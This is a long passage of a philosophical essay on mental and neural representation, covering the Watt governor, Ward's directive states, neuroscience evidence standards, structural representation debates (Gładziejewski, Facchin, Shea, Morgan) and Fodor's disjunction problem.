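Bechtel's best evidence might be what happens when the speed changes suddenly. Ignoring friction, the angle changes according to

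d²θ/dt² = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ

When the arms have settled, the two terms on the right cancel. Suppose someone disconnects a loom and the engine jumps from 7 to 8 radians per second. The arms are still at 48° but start to accelerate outwards at about 7.4 radians per second squared. If the speed stayed at 8, they would reach 59° in roughly a quarter of a second and then swing past it. In the meantime, the valve is open as far as it should be for an engine running at 7.

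If the angle represents the current speed, it is wrong for that quarter of a second, as a representation should be able to be. If it represents a kind of running average of recent speeds, it was not wrong at all. Or we could follow van Gelder and say that the angle has no fixed meaning while the engine is changing speed. Nothing about the governor favours one of these descriptions over the others, since the valve moves in the same way under all three.

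The lag makes the arms weakly decoupled, but only in the sense that every physical link takes time, just as the second domino falls slightly later than the first. In the governor, the delay is purely a nuisance, because it can make the engine speed up and slow down repeatedly before it settles. An emulator's independence is useful to the system that contains it, because it lets the system act before feedback arrives or when none is coming. If we require a state's independence to be useful in this way, the emulator qualifies as a stand-in and the arm angle does not.

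### States that direct action

The arm angle and the position estimate might both represent how things are. A robot also has directive states, which shape what it does, such as the one that sends it to its dock when its battery is low. This state can't stand in for the robot being at the dock in Haugeland's sense, because its function is to get the robot there. Ward argues that philosophers have neglected directive states, and she proposes a separate test for them.

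Ward first identifies the directive counterpart of a receptor, a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour. She calls this a trigger. For example, when a motoneuron in the spinal cord fires, it releases a chemical that makes a muscle contract, and it has no other way to make it contract. Similarly, the heart distributes oxygen by contracting and pushing blood around the body. Ward thinks it would be strange to say that the heart's contractions represent a command to the blood, and she says the same of the motoneuron and the muscle.

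Unlike a trigger, the same state of the premotor cortex, a brain area that helps prepare movements, can lead a monkey to grasp an object with different fingers or from a different starting position, depending on what the object and the hand require. Ward counts a directive state as a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. The contribution is specific if small changes to the state make small changes to the outcome. This specificity requirement excludes the parts of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced while throwing a ball, because they support almost any action, not just throwing.

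The word "can" matters because a premotor state that happens to produce the same grasp every time would still count if it would produce a different one after the monkey lost a finger. Ward's reason is that the state's content then explains something. When the movements vary but the outcome stays the same, the outcome is what they have in common. If a state always causes the same movement, we can explain the movement by its cause alone.

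By this test, the stairs unit in the vacuum cleaner is a trigger, because it only reverses the wheels. The state that sends the robot home could be a representation, if it can lead the robot round the sofa one day and out from under the bed another. Ward also applies the test to the governor. The arms do not represent a command to the valve, because they can move the valve in only one way, through the linkage.

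An obvious objection is that any behaviour becomes many if we describe it finely enough. A motoneuron releases a chemical onto its muscle at several places, and we could count each release as a different way of contracting the muscle. We could also count a heart's beating at 80 and at 90 beats a minute as different behaviours. Ward offers two replies. We could let the purpose of the explanation decide which differences count, but then a state would represent something only relative to an explanation. Or we could count two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. She admits that the second reply may be circular or raise the same problem in another form.

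The linkage between the governor's arms and the valve is a harder case than the one Ward discusses. Its length largely determines the speed at which the engine settles. The governor holds the engine at roughly that speed by opening the valve further under a heavy load and closing it further under a light one. A small change in the length changes the speed slightly. So the linkage seems to make a specific contribution to an outcome through different behaviours, yet few people would say that a metal rod represents a target speed. Ward could reply that the swinging balls, not the rod, prompt the valve to move. Her test would then also depend on what counts as prompting a behaviour.

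### The dispute over evidence in neuroscience

Neuroscientists usually look for a brain state that is closely connected to the world, not one that doesn't need such a connection. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort neuroscientists' findings into four kinds. In their example, researchers record a brain response while a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. The hypothesis is that the response represents ripeness.

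The first kind of finding, sensitivity, measures how well someone could infer the ripeness from the response. Pohl and colleagues define it with two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H, measures how uncertain we are about something, and mutual information, I, measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If s is the ripeness and r is the response, sensitivity is I(s; r) / H(s). The second kind, specificity, is I(s; r) / H(r), the share of the variation in the response that carries information about ripeness.

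Suppose that half the apples are ripe and that the response has four equally common levels, two that occur only with ripe apples and two only with unripe ones. The response removes the entire 1 bit of uncertainty about ripeness, so its sensitivity is 1. But the response has an entropy of 2 bits, and ripeness accounts for only 1 of them, so its specificity is one half.

Invariance, the third kind, concerns whether other features affect the response when ripeness stays the same. A brain cell that responds to red will seem perfectly sensitive to ripeness if every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one is green. If the researchers switch to a variety whose colour has nothing to do with ripeness, the cell's sensitivity to ripeness drops to zero. A good score is therefore reliable only if the researchers thought of the right alternatives.

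The fourth kind is functionality, which means that the brain uses the information. A response might predict whether the person eats the apple only because activity has spread to it from the area that causes the behavior. The best evidence comes from intervening on the response itself, such as by stimulating area MT in monkeys as they judge moving dots.

The Watt governor would do very well on these measures. Once its arms have settled, at any speed fast enough to lift them, we can infer the speed from their angle and vice versa. At a given speed, boiler pressure doesn't affect the angle. If someone lifts the arms by hand, the valve closes. Pohl and colleagues don't present their four dimensions as a definition, and they describe functionality as making information available to other cognitive processes, which a steam engine doesn't have. But then we need to know what makes a process cognitive,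 and we can't learn that from the measurements. Pohl and colleagues also set aside imagining, hypothetical reasoning and representations of goals because these can occur independently of the state of the world, but the stand-in idea is clearest in cases like imagining.

The neurologist John Krakauer and William Ramsey raised a similar objection to a 2024 version of the proposal. In *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, they accept that there are representations at higher levels of analysis, but argue that what researchers commonly present as evidence for neural representations does not show that they exist.

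Experiments on the visual area MT illustrate the argument that calling cells causal mediators explains the results as well as calling them representations. Suppose that some cells usually become active when dots move upwards, and that their activity makes a monkey more likely to report upward motion. We should then expect stimulating those cells to produce more reports of upward motion. This prediction follows from the causal chain, whether or not the cells represent anything.

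Sprevak and Fallon report that Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence, based, for example, on how higher-level computations "consume" the state. Suppose a monkey watches a ball roll behind a screen and looks to where it should come out. Some cells stay active while the ball is hidden, and changing their activity shifts when the monkey expects the ball, just as a different speed would. The monkey would then be using the activity in place of the ball's speed to work out when the ball will emerge. This would be much better evidence of a stand-in than a change in a single report, though a determined sceptic could still describe each step in terms of causes.

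One experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite comes closer to testing for decoupling. People and monkeys who watch a moving picture of a transparent, rotating cylinder see it turn first one way and then the other, although the picture fits both directions equally well. Activity in MT predicts which direction the viewer will report. The picture doesn't determine this activity, so the two are weakly decoupled. But a relay with some random variation would give the same result, so the experiment doesn't show that anything stands in for the cylinder.

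Other defenders of neural representation think the word serves a different purpose. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that calling a cell's activity a representation of an edge gives neuroscientists a convenient justification for focusing on the edge, when many other causes lie between it and the cell, including the light and the activity of the retina. This may well explain why the word is useful, but it is a weaker answer to Krakauer and Ramsey, because a researcher can say that the edge is the cause of interest without claiming that anything stands in for it.

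In *Evidence for Representation*, Aizawa looks instead to research on how rats navigate. In 1948, the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats have cognitive maps, to explain how they found their way through mazes. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded cells that they took to represent a rat's position and orientation. Aizawa calls this "coordinating" an inference from behaviour with recordings from single cells, and he thinks the behaviour was itself a reason to believe in the representation. This fits the stand-in idea well, since a rat that heads for food it cannot sense has a representation-hungry problem. But Aizawa admits that nobody has yet explained what the coordination consists in. Without that explanation, we can't say why these cells, rather than others that vary with position, stand in for it.

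Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, advise scientists not to abandon a line of research just because philosophers argue that mere causal detectors aren't representations, since those arguments are disputed. This is reasonable advice about which experiments to do, but it doesn't make the results evidence that a state stands in for anything.

### Perception, where the thing is usually present

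If strong decoupling were necessary for representation, much of perception might not count. When you look at a friend across a table, your visual state depends on the friend the whole time. Yet most people would give seeing as one of their first examples of representing the world.

The usual reply is that representation requires only that a state be able to work in the thing's absence, even if the thing is present. A visual state of the friend would then qualify if, say, a life-size photograph could also produce it. But a receptor can also become active without its usual cause, as when the black rug sets off the stairs unit. If decouplability requires only misfiring, the criterion no longer excludes receptors. The robot's behavior when the rug sets off the unit is no evidence that it uses the unit as a stand-in for stairs.

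Another reply starts from perceptual constancy. As your friend walks from two metres away to four, the image on your retina shrinks to half its height, but the friend doesn't seem to shrink. According to Ward, the philosopher Tyler Burge uses cases like this to separate perception from mere registration of stimuli, since a perceptual state can stay the same while the stimulation of the sense organs changes considerably. Burge claims only that constancy and representation roughly go together, not that constancy is an independent test for representation. The problem of grain also comes up again, because moving the friend by a millimetre changes the stimulation slightly, so by a fine enough standard even the earliest visual states would have constancy.

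When a friend walks away, their image on the retina shrinks, but they still look about the same height. This effect, called size constancy, keeps the visual state stable as the light reaching the eye changes, and so ties it more closely to the friend's real height. Constancy is therefore a reason to say that perception is about things in the world rather than patterns of light. But it doesn't show that anything stands in for an absent object, because the visual state still depends on the friend.

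One can also accept that some perception involves no stand-in. Barkasi and Openshaw, in *Perceiving objects the brain does not represent*, argue that a person can experience an object without their sensory systems constructing a representation of it. They mean a representation whose content could in principle be detached from the flow of information from the object. One of their examples is looking at a medium-sized group of nearby objects. If they are right, perception does not always require representation in this sense, and the stand-in criterion may correctly exclude some cases of seeing.

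### States that last but stand for nothing

The criterion also has to cope with states that outlast their causes. When the vacuum cleaner hits a table leg, it may get a dent in its bumper that remains after someone has moved the table. The dent may even make the robot pull to the left when the table is no longer there, but it doesn't stand in for the table. An old position reading in a part of the robot's memory that no program reads has also outlasted its cause, but it has no effect on anything.

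The definition of a stand-in excludes both, because the system doesn't use either state in place of something else to guide its behaviour. A latch is a less clear case. Suppose an engineer connects the stairs unit to a switch that stays on for five seconds after the stairs leave the camera's view, and the robot keeps reversing until the switch goes off. The switch guides useful behaviour while the stairs are out of sight, so it seems strongly decoupled, but it is still hard to see it as more than a relay that turns off late.

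Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya would exclude the latch by requiring that a system be able to discover its own mistakes. If you take some white grains for salt, you expect them to taste salty, and when they don't, you can tell you were wrong. They simulated a small network with units for "salt" and "sugar" that can keep themselves active once switched on. Other units become active when an expected property is missing or an unexpected one appears, and can switch the first units off. By their standard, a feed-forward network, in which activation passes only from input to output, has no representations. Such a network may classify a young face with painted wrinkles as old, but it has no expectations about the person that could turn out to be false.

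The robot's emulator comes closer to meeting this standard, since it compares its prediction with the camera's measurement and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. The latch makes no such comparison. However, the requirement seems too strong as a general condition, because a person may hold a lifelong false belief about something they can never check, and that belief is still a representation.

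A better way to separate the latch from the emulator is to compare how they change while the camera is covered. If the robot drives thirty centimetres, the emulator's estimate of its position also changes by thirty centimetres, and if the robot drives back, the estimate returns to where it started. The latch is either on or off, however far the robot is from the stairs and whichever way it is facing. The robot can use the estimate in place of its real position because the two change together, even when the position has no influence on the estimate. Haugeland's requirement that a representation belong to a wider scheme excludes the latch for much the same reason.

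## Does sharing the structure of the world make a state a representation?

Ramsey imagines two toy cars that have to get through an S-shaped track with a wall on each side. One has rods sticking out at its front corners. If it drifts too close to a wall, the wall pushes a rod in, and the rod turns the wheels away. As Morgan (2013) describes it in *Representations gone mental*, the other car instead carries a groove with the same S shape as the track. As the car moves forward, a rudder runs along the groove and turns the steering wheel, so the car turns left and right where the track does.

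On a good run, someone watching from outside might not be able to tell the cars apart. But without the walls, the rod car drives straight on, while the groove car still steers through the S. On a mirror image of the track, the rod car does as well as before, and the groove car hits the wall at the first bend.

Ramsey counts only the groove as a representation. The rods pass a push from the wall to the wheels, and that is all we need to know about them to explain how the car stays on the track. To explain how the other car stays on the track, we also have to mention that its groove has the same shape as the track. The car uses the groove in place of the track, much as a driver uses a map. Ramsey chose a mindless toy to make the point that nobody has to read the groove for it to be a representation.

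A structural representation is a vehicle, like the groove, whose internal relations mirror relations in its target and which a system uses because of that mirroring. Artiga (2026) explains that the idea matters so much to philosophers of cognitive science because critics had argued that we can explain the mind without representations, and structural representations looked like the hardest cases to explain away.

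### What two things share when they share a structure

A structural representation shares only a pattern of relations with its target. A mental image of an orange isn't orange, so a brain state can't represent things by looking like them.

Suppose the town of Birch is 30 km from the town of Alder and 40 km from the town of Cedar, and Alder and Cedar are 50 km apart. On a map, three dots lie 3, 4 and 5 cm apart in the same arrangement, and each dot corresponds to a different town. If one dot is to the left of another, its town is west of the other's town, and if one pair of dots is further apart than another pair, so are their towns.

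In general, a structural correspondence consists of a mapping f, which pairs the parts of the vehicle with parts of the target, and a relation on each side, R among the parts of the vehicle and R* among the parts of the target, such that

if x R y, then f(x) R* f(y)

for all the parts x and y. The two relations can be of different kinds. In a thermometer, "higher column" corresponds to "hotter room", and in a robot's memory, "larger number" might correspond to "further east".

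Mathematicians call a mapping an isomorphism if it pairs the parts of two structures one to one, leaves nothing out, and preserves the relations among the parts. Morgan prefers homomorphism, a looser notion that also preserves relations but allows many parts to map to one. Homomorphism suits real maps better, since a single dot stands for all the houses in Birch.

Correspondence of this kind isn't enough for representation. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that if one thing resembles another, the second also resembles the first, and that everything resembles itself. The three towns correspond to the dots on the map, but they don't represent the map. A homomorphism need not hold in both directions, which answers part of the objection, but everything is still homomorphic to itself, whether or not it represents itself.

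### Four conditions

Paweł Gładziejewski, a philosopher of cognitive science, has proposed the best-known account of what else is needed. Facchin (2021), in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, calls it the most demanding account available. A state inside a system is a structural representation of a target if it meets four conditions:

1. Resemblance: the state corresponds in structure to the target.
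2. Guidance: the system uses this correspondence to guide its actions towards the target.
3. Detachability: the state is decouplable from the target.
4. Detectable error: the system can detect when the state is wrong about the target.

Gładziejewski took these conditions from ordinary maps. The dots on a map are arranged like the towns, and a driver uses the arrangement to choose the shortest road from Alder to Cedar. She can do this at home, before visiting either town. If she keeps getting lost, she can conclude that the map is wrong. Gładziejewski uses this analogy to answer the job-description challenge, arguing that anything inside a system that works the way a map does has the job of representing.

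The guidance condition also deals with Goodman's objection, because the driver uses the dots to find her way around the towns and not the other way round.

Ramsey's own example doesn't meet all four conditions. When the groove car hits a wall, nothing in the car registers that the groove was wrong. Morgan adds that the car can't use the groove offline, because the rudder moves only when the car does. Morgan's claim may be slightly too strong, since we could hold the car in the air with its motor running and watch the wheels steer through the whole S. But the car couldn't use this rehearsal to plan anything.

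Ramsey's groove can fail these conditions and still be a representation if those conditions describe only one way of representing. Lee and Calder (2023) read them this way in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, taking them to be sufficient but not necessary for representation in general. Gładziejewski had made the stronger claim that only structural representations are genuine. *Madness Rather than Method*, a commentary on his book, objects to this claim and argues that one of his conditions is too strong because it excludes biologically plausible cases.

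### Resemblance as a cause of success

A state could resemble its target and guide action without the resemblance contributing to the system's success. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski therefore hold, in *Structural representations* (2017), that the resemblance itself must cause that success. They call it the "fuel of success" and explain this with an interventionist account of causation, on which one thing is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second. So the system should succeed more often if we improve the resemblance and less often if we worsen it.

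Suppose our robot vacuum cleaner works in a corridor with six doors in a row and stores its current door as a number from 1 to 6. To reach another door, it subtracts the current door's number from the destination's and drives that many doors to the right, or to the left if the answer is negative. All 30 possible trips succeed.

Now suppose an engineer swaps two of the numbers, so that the robot stores 6 for the second door and 2 for the sixth. To go from the second door to the fifth, it calculates 5 − 6 = −1 and drives one door to the left instead of three to the right. The 12 trips that avoid both doors still succeed, but the other 18 fail. By making the numbers resemble the corridor less, the engineer has made the robot less successful.

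A second robot looks up its moves instead of subtracting. Its list has 30 moves, one for each combination of starting door and destination. If the engineer swaps the same two numbers throughout, both in the list and in the robot's record of where it is, all 30 trips still succeed. The numbers still guide this robot, but their order makes no difference. If someone builds a seventh door, the first robot needs only the number 7 because it uses the order, while the second needs 12 more entries.

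Facchin doubts that passing such a test is enough to make something a representation. A gun fires more randomly the less its firing pin's position depends on the trigger's. So if we call the pin accurate when its position fits the trigger's, accuracy is causally relevant to the gun's success, but few people would conclude that guns contain representations. This is a fair objection to any test that mentions only accuracy, but a weaker one to a test for resemblance between patterns of relations, because the gun doesn't seem to use any relation among the pin's positions.

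Facchin also mentions evidence that people who are too optimistic about their future tend to have better mental health. Their beliefs seem to help because they are false, yet beliefs are surely representations. Facchin presents this as another reason to think the test is not sufficient, but a representation that fails the test would instead show that the test is not necessary.

### Why resemblance alone is cheap

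The requirement that resemblance do some work is important because resemblance by itself is extremely easy to find. Suppose a system has six internal states, A to F, and we want to match them to the six doors. We can do this in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways. Take any of these matchings, however arbitrary, and call it f. Then define a relation R among the states by the following rule:

x R y if and only if the door f(x) is to the left of the door f(y)

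The states now correspond perfectly to the corridor, because we defined R so that they would. If f matches the doors from left to right with D, A, F, B, E and C, then R holds between D and A, between D and F, between A and F, and so on, for 15 pairs in all. R may be a strange relation, but mathematically it is as good as any other. We can define a relation in the same way for each of the other 719 matchings.

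We have used only the fact that the system has six different states. If resemblance under some relation or other were enough for representation, every system with six states would represent the corridor in 720 ways. It would also represent the six strings of a guitar and any other set of six things. Lee and Calder make the same point about the rat's hippocampus, the part of its brain that seems to contain a map. Its cells may correspond to the maze, but they also correspond to many other things. Researchers who try to match a neural network to a simpler program run into the same problem.

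Ramsey answers that what a structure models depends on what we are trying to explain. If we want to explain how a rat finds its way home, the map in its brain is a map of its surroundings. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then not have been about anything in particular until scientists studied the rats. He thinks a better answer, which Ramsey also hints at, is that the map's causes and effects limit which resemblances count toward what it represents.

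### Relations that the system uses

Nicholas Shea developed an answer of this kind in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). According to Facchin's summary, a correspondence is exploitable only if the system's behaviour is sensitive to the relation among its internal states, and only if the things those states correspond to, and the relations among those things, matter for what the system does.

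Requiring sensitivity to the relation rules out most of the 720 matchings. In the robot that subtracts, the order of the numbers affects what happens next, so we have to use "smaller than" instead of inventing a relation to suit the matching. Only one matching always pairs a smaller number with a door further to the left. The other 719 need relations that make no difference to the robot.

This doesn't yet tell us that the numbers correspond to doors. From 1 to 6, they also match the days from Monday to Saturday. Shea excludes the days because they have no significance for the robot's task, which is to get from one door to another. (He then needs an account of what gives a system its task, which is part of the larger question of how states get their content.)

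Facchin describes Shea's example of a resemblance that nothing exploits. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators. Imagine that they have three calls for three predators, with higher-pitched calls for taller predators. A monkey that hears a call responds only to that call and doesn't compare its pitch with that of other calls, so the correspondence between pitch and height doesn't help it.

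Place cells in the rat's hippocampus are a more promising case. Each cell becomes active when the rat is in a particular place, so on its own it looks like a receptor. But Lee and Calder say that the strength of the connections between the cells also corresponds to distances in the rat's surroundings. If activity spreads along these connections and helps the rat choose a route, then the rat is using relations among the cells, not just the response of each one. Activity does sweep ahead through the place cells when a rat is about to move, but Segundo-Ortin and Hutto, two critics of structural representation, doubt that we know enough to say that the brain uses these sweeps to stand for the available routes. Lee and Calder answer that we should collect more evidence before concluding that the cells don't work as a map.

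Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, makes a related distinction for neural networks between the ways a medium can vary and the variations that the operations on it respond to. A layer with a thousand units can vary in a thousand independent ways, but later layers may respond to only a few of them. A researcher might therefore find a map of the world in variations that don't affect the network's output.

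### The attack from receptors

Several philosophers argue that receptors meet the same conditions. If they do, then either structural representations are not representations after all, or receptors are.

Morgan takes the second view. He starts from the definition given by C. Randy Gallistel, a psychologist who studies how animals navigate. For Gallistel, one system represents another if the two correspond in structure, if causal influence from the represented system maintains the correspondence, and if the animal uses the correspondence to guide its behaviour. Morgan argues that, apart from the word "structure", this is what Dretske said about receptors. The word excludes nothing, because if a state varies reliably with something in the world, relations among its values correspond to relations in the world. Even a warning light for low oil has two states that correspond to two conditions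 of the engine. Morgan says that the light measures less finely than a fuel gauge but is no less a measuring instrument.

Morgan's main example is the circadian clock, a chemical mechanism with a cycle of about 24 hours. Daylight keeps it in step with the earth's rotation, and it helps living things act at the right time of day. Both Gallistel and Dretske count it as a representation. Plants have such clocks too. *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turns its leaves overnight to face the place where the sun will rise, and can keep doing this for several days without sunlight, so adding detachability to the conditions doesn't exclude the plant. Morgan concludes that receptors and structural representations are the same thing, and that neither is distinctively mental.

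Nirshberg and Shapiro (2021) also reject a sharp division between receptors and structural representations. Facchin quotes their remark that the two have "a common fate", but his conclusion is the opposite of Morgan's. He accepts Ramsey's argument that receptors are only causal mediators. If structural representations do only what receptors do, they are only causal mediators too.

### A thermostat against the four conditions

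In a thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room gets warmer, because one metal expands more than the other. When the strip bends far enough, it breaks an electrical contact and the furnace turns off. The strip is a standard example of a receptor, and Facchin starts his argument with it.

The strip easily meets the resemblance condition. Each amount of bending goes with a temperature, and more bending goes with more heat.

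Guidance is more difficult. The strip controls the furnace, but Gładziejewski and Miłkowski deny that a receptor's resemblance to its target contributes to such control. According to Facchin's report of their argument, a thermostat could still work if its strip bent by different amounts at three temperatures but in the wrong order, as long as each state of the strip caused the right response. The order would matter no more than the order of the numbers does for the robot with a list.

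This is true of a thermostat with a separate switch for each state, but an ordinary one has a single contact. Suppose the strip bends by 1 mm at 18 °C, 2 mm at 20 °C and 3 mm at 22 °C, and the contact breaks at 1.5 mm. The furnace then runs at 18 °C and is off at the two higher temperatures. If the strip instead bent by 3, 1 and 2 mm, the furnace would be off at 18 °C and would run at 20 °C. The dial also depends on the order, because it moves the contact, and turning it further sets a higher temperature only if a hotter strip bends more. So an ordinary thermostat does seem to exploit a resemblance, though a very slight one.

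Facchin has a different argument, which he thinks applies to every receptor. Suppose the room is at 18, then 20, then 22 °C, but the strip goes through its states for 18, then 22, then 20 °C. The furnace will do the wrong thing. Facchin concludes that the thermostat relies on a match between the order of the strip's states and the order of the temperatures. He says the same about the monkeys, who will die if their calls come in a different order from the predators.

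But in both cases the problem is an error at a particular moment. The thermostat keeps no record of the strip's earlier states, so it can't respond to their order. If the same temperatures came in a different order, each with the right state of the strip, nothing would go wrong. The strip's states match the temperatures over time because the strip is right at each moment, and that match explains nothing more. Facchin would reply that reliable response is a kind of structural resemblance. But then the rods on Ramsey's first car have it too, since the walls push them in at the right times. So this kind of resemblance can't be what makes the groove different.

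The thermostat fails the other two conditions. If we wrap the strip in insulation, it stops responding to the room, and nothing in the thermostat checks whether the strip is right. Facchin doesn't claim that the thermostat meets these conditions, but he argues that receptors in more complicated machines can, and he describes several robots.

One kind of robot gathers scattered cubes into heaps. It turns away from any cube that its side sensors detect, but it can't sense what is directly in front of it, so it sometimes pushes a cube along. It keeps pushing only while its sensors detect nothing. Facchin says that the sensors are then guiding the robot's behaviour towards a cube they are not in contact with. But a side sensor that detects nothing is correctly registering that there is no cube at the side, not standing in for the cube in front.

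Another robot has to follow a moving target with its camera. When the target is out of view, random activity in one unit makes the robot spin until it finds the target. This behaviour starts inside the robot and concerns something absent. But the unit makes the robot spin in the same way wherever the target is, so it can't be standing in for the target's position.

Facchin's best case is a robot built by Simon Bovet. It has a small network for each of its senses and for its motors. Each network compares its current state with the state predicted from the other networks, and passes on the difference. For example, when the robot moves forward, the prediction for the visual network is an expanding scene. These differences drive the motors. The robot learned to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze by turning towards the side on which it had felt a touch, although it had no contact with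 the reward at the start.

According to Facchin, the units in this robot are receptors and meet all four conditions. But he admits in a footnote that the system behaves as if it were comparing its input with the output of a forward model (or emulator). So the receptors that come closest to meeting the conditions belong to a system that seems to predict what it will sense. We could just as well take this as evidence that the system represents something.

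### A smoke alarm with a memory

Facchin anticipates this reply and offers an example in which he thinks there is clearly no representation. A smoke alarm on a ceiling rings when smoke from a fire reaches it. Suppose that fires in the building also produce a heavy, poisonous smoke that stays near the floor, where the alarm can't detect it, and lingers after the fire is out. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores electrical energy while the alarm is ringing and releases it slowly afterwards. A longer fire produces more heavy smoke and leaves more energy in the capacitor, so the alarm keeps ringing for about as long as the heavy smoke remains.

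The energy stored in the capacitor corresponds to the amount of heavy smoke, the alarm depends on this correspondence, and the smoke never touches the device. This meets three of the four conditions. To meet the last one, Facchin adds a timer that silences the alarm if the temperature does not rise, on the assumption that there was no fire. The capacitor now meets all four conditions, yet Facchin says it is only a battery that keeps the bell ringing.

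This is a better counterexample than the robots, because the energy in the capacitor rises and falls with the smoke, whereas the latch that kept the vacuum cleaner reversing for five seconds was either on or off. Even so, a capacitor might be able to represent something. Engineers used to build analogue computers, in which the voltage on a capacitor could stand for a changing quantity such as an aircraft's speed. If the engineer has chosen a capacitor that loses its energy as fast as the smoke clears, the smoke alarm contains a crude version of such a computer. People who share Facchin's intuition may be influenced by the fact that the capacitor also powers the bell.

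He is more convincing about the timer. Adding it doesn't change how the capacitor works, so it is hard to see how it could turn a battery into a representation. This is a reason to drop detectable error from the conditions, or to explain better why it matters, but not to think that no structural representation is a representation.

### Three ways to reply

Lee and Calder sort the objections to structural representation into five types. Three are conceptual:

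- Parts of a brain are not the kind of thing that can represent.
- The four conditions don't describe the job of a representation.
- Structural resemblance doesn't give a state any content.

The other two are empirical:

- The best theories of cognition do without structural representations.
- The best theories appear to include them, but on a correct reading they don't.

The receptor objection concerns the job a state must do to count as a representation, so it is conceptual. More recordings from brains or networks would not settle it, because the two sides disagree about what the recordings would have to show.

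Lee and Calder accept Facchin's examples for the sake of argument and consider three replies. First, defenders could look for a fifth condition that maps meet and receptors don't, but nobody has yet proposed one. Second, they could specify how strong the resemblance must be, or treat representation as a matter of degree, so that a thermostat represents to a far smaller degree than a map for planning new routes. Third, they could accept that some receptors are representations. Lee and Calder point out that this would not make representations ubiquitous, since a single neuron that fires in response to a stimulus still doesn't meet the conditions.

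The two robots in the corridor have the same six numbers, which correspond equally well to the doors, but only one robot subtracts them. The robots differ in whether their processing uses the numbers' order, and degree of resemblance doesn't quite capture that difference.

Maley (2026), in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that structural and analogue representations are the same kind of thing. In a liquid thermometer, a familiar analogue representation, the height of the liquid varies with the temperature. Maley extends the account of such simple cases to more complex ones, such as maps. If he is right, we shouldn't expect a boundary between map-like and thermometer-like states. But he sets aside the question of whether structural representations are genuine representations. A thermometer on a wall represents the temperature to people who read it, but we can't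 infer from this whether a similar state inside a machine represents anything to the machine.

### Which receptors come back in

To disqualify structural representations, Facchin needs the premise that a receptor is never a representation. Ramsey's examples don't establish this, because a receptor may do more than respond reliably. If a receptor also belongs to a set of states whose relations the system uses to deal with the world, then we have the same reason to call it a representation as we had for the groove. (Facchin himself limits his conclusion to structural representations. He allows that other kinds, such as the total that a program passes on when it calculates an average, may still meet Ramsey's challenge.)

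So the objection gives us more reason to count some receptors as representations than to exclude maps. The place cells would count if the rat uses the connections between them to choose its route. The thermostat is a borderline case, because it uses only the order of the strip's states. The unit that makes the vacuum cleaner back away from stairs doesn't count, because the robot doesn't use any relation between that unit's states or between it and other units. We may also have to count the mallow's clock, as Morgan does. This would be awkward for a theory of the mind, but it matters less if we only want to know whether a machine has a model of its surroundings.

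For neural networks, the arrangement of the activations is only half of the evidence that they represent the world. Morgan describes cluster analysis, which measures how far apart a trained network's patterns of activation are. Patterns for similar things are often close together. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who have long defended neural networks as models of the mind, call these distances "literally isomorphic" with similarities in the world.

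Unlike the monkeys with their calls, a network usually responds to the distances between patterns to some extent. Because each layer works on weighted sums, patterns that are very close together tend to have similar effects. This may be enough to explain why a network treats a new photograph of a cat like the old ones, but it doesn't show that the network can use the distance between two patterns to work out a route, as the robot does when it subtracts one door's number from another's.

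## What makes a state about the world, and can training supply it?

A theory of content must explain why a state is about one thing rather than another. To say that the corridor robot's numbers are about doors and not days of the week, for example, Shea has to explain what gives the robot its task.

### The problem of error

If a state is about whatever causes it, as the simplest theory of content holds, it can never be wrong. Suppose dogs cause a certain brain state, and one evening a horse in poor light causes it too. The state then means "dog, or horse in poor light", so it is correct about the horse. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent error. The farmhand's unit couldn't be wrong either, before learning gave it a function.

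The American philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply it to claims about neural networks and add a difficulty about distance. The dog causes the brain state by way of reflected light and an image on the retina. The light and the image also cause the state, so why is the state about the dog and not about the image?

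A theory of content must distinguish what causes a state from what the state is about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The paper is the target, the thing the person is representing on this occasion, and the content is "cat". The person misrepresents the paper because the content doesn't match the target.

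### The frog and the pellet

Frogs respond to small dark moving spots, and in 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues traced this response to fibres in the frog's optic nerve. The response makes a frog snap at flies in a pond and just as readily at pellets in a laboratory.

If the frog's state means "fly", it is wrong about the pellet and also about an edible beetle, even though the beetle is a meal. If it means "food", it is wrong about the pellet and right about the beetle. If it means "small dark moving thing", it is right about both, and a frog that swallows a pellet is unlucky rather than mistaken. The frog behaves the same way whichever meaning is correct, so we can't choose between them by showing it more objects and recording whether it snaps.

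Informational theories try to identify what a state represents by looking at what it indicates when conditions are good. A state can then mean "dog" even if a horse sets it off in poor light. This doesn't help with the frog, which snaps at pellets in perfect light. We could say that conditions are good only when the small dark things nearby are food, but that assumes the answer. Before his account of recruitment by learning, Dretske looked at what a state indicated while the organism was learning to use it. But a pellet might have set off the state during that period too if the animal had been shown one, and the frog may not have learned its response at all.

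Correlations are an even worse guide to content in large neural networks. Landau and Keren report a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and properties of the world grows with the size of a model. So a researcher who inferred content from correlations alone could attribute more contents to a larger network simply because it is larger.

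### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution relies on what would happen if we broke different causal links, rather than on biological history. Horses in poor light cause the "dog" state only because they look like dogs. If dogs stopped causing the state, horses would stop too, but dogs would still cause it if horses looked different and no longer did. The link from horses depends on the link from dogs, but not the reverse, so the state is about dogs and is in error when a horse causes it.

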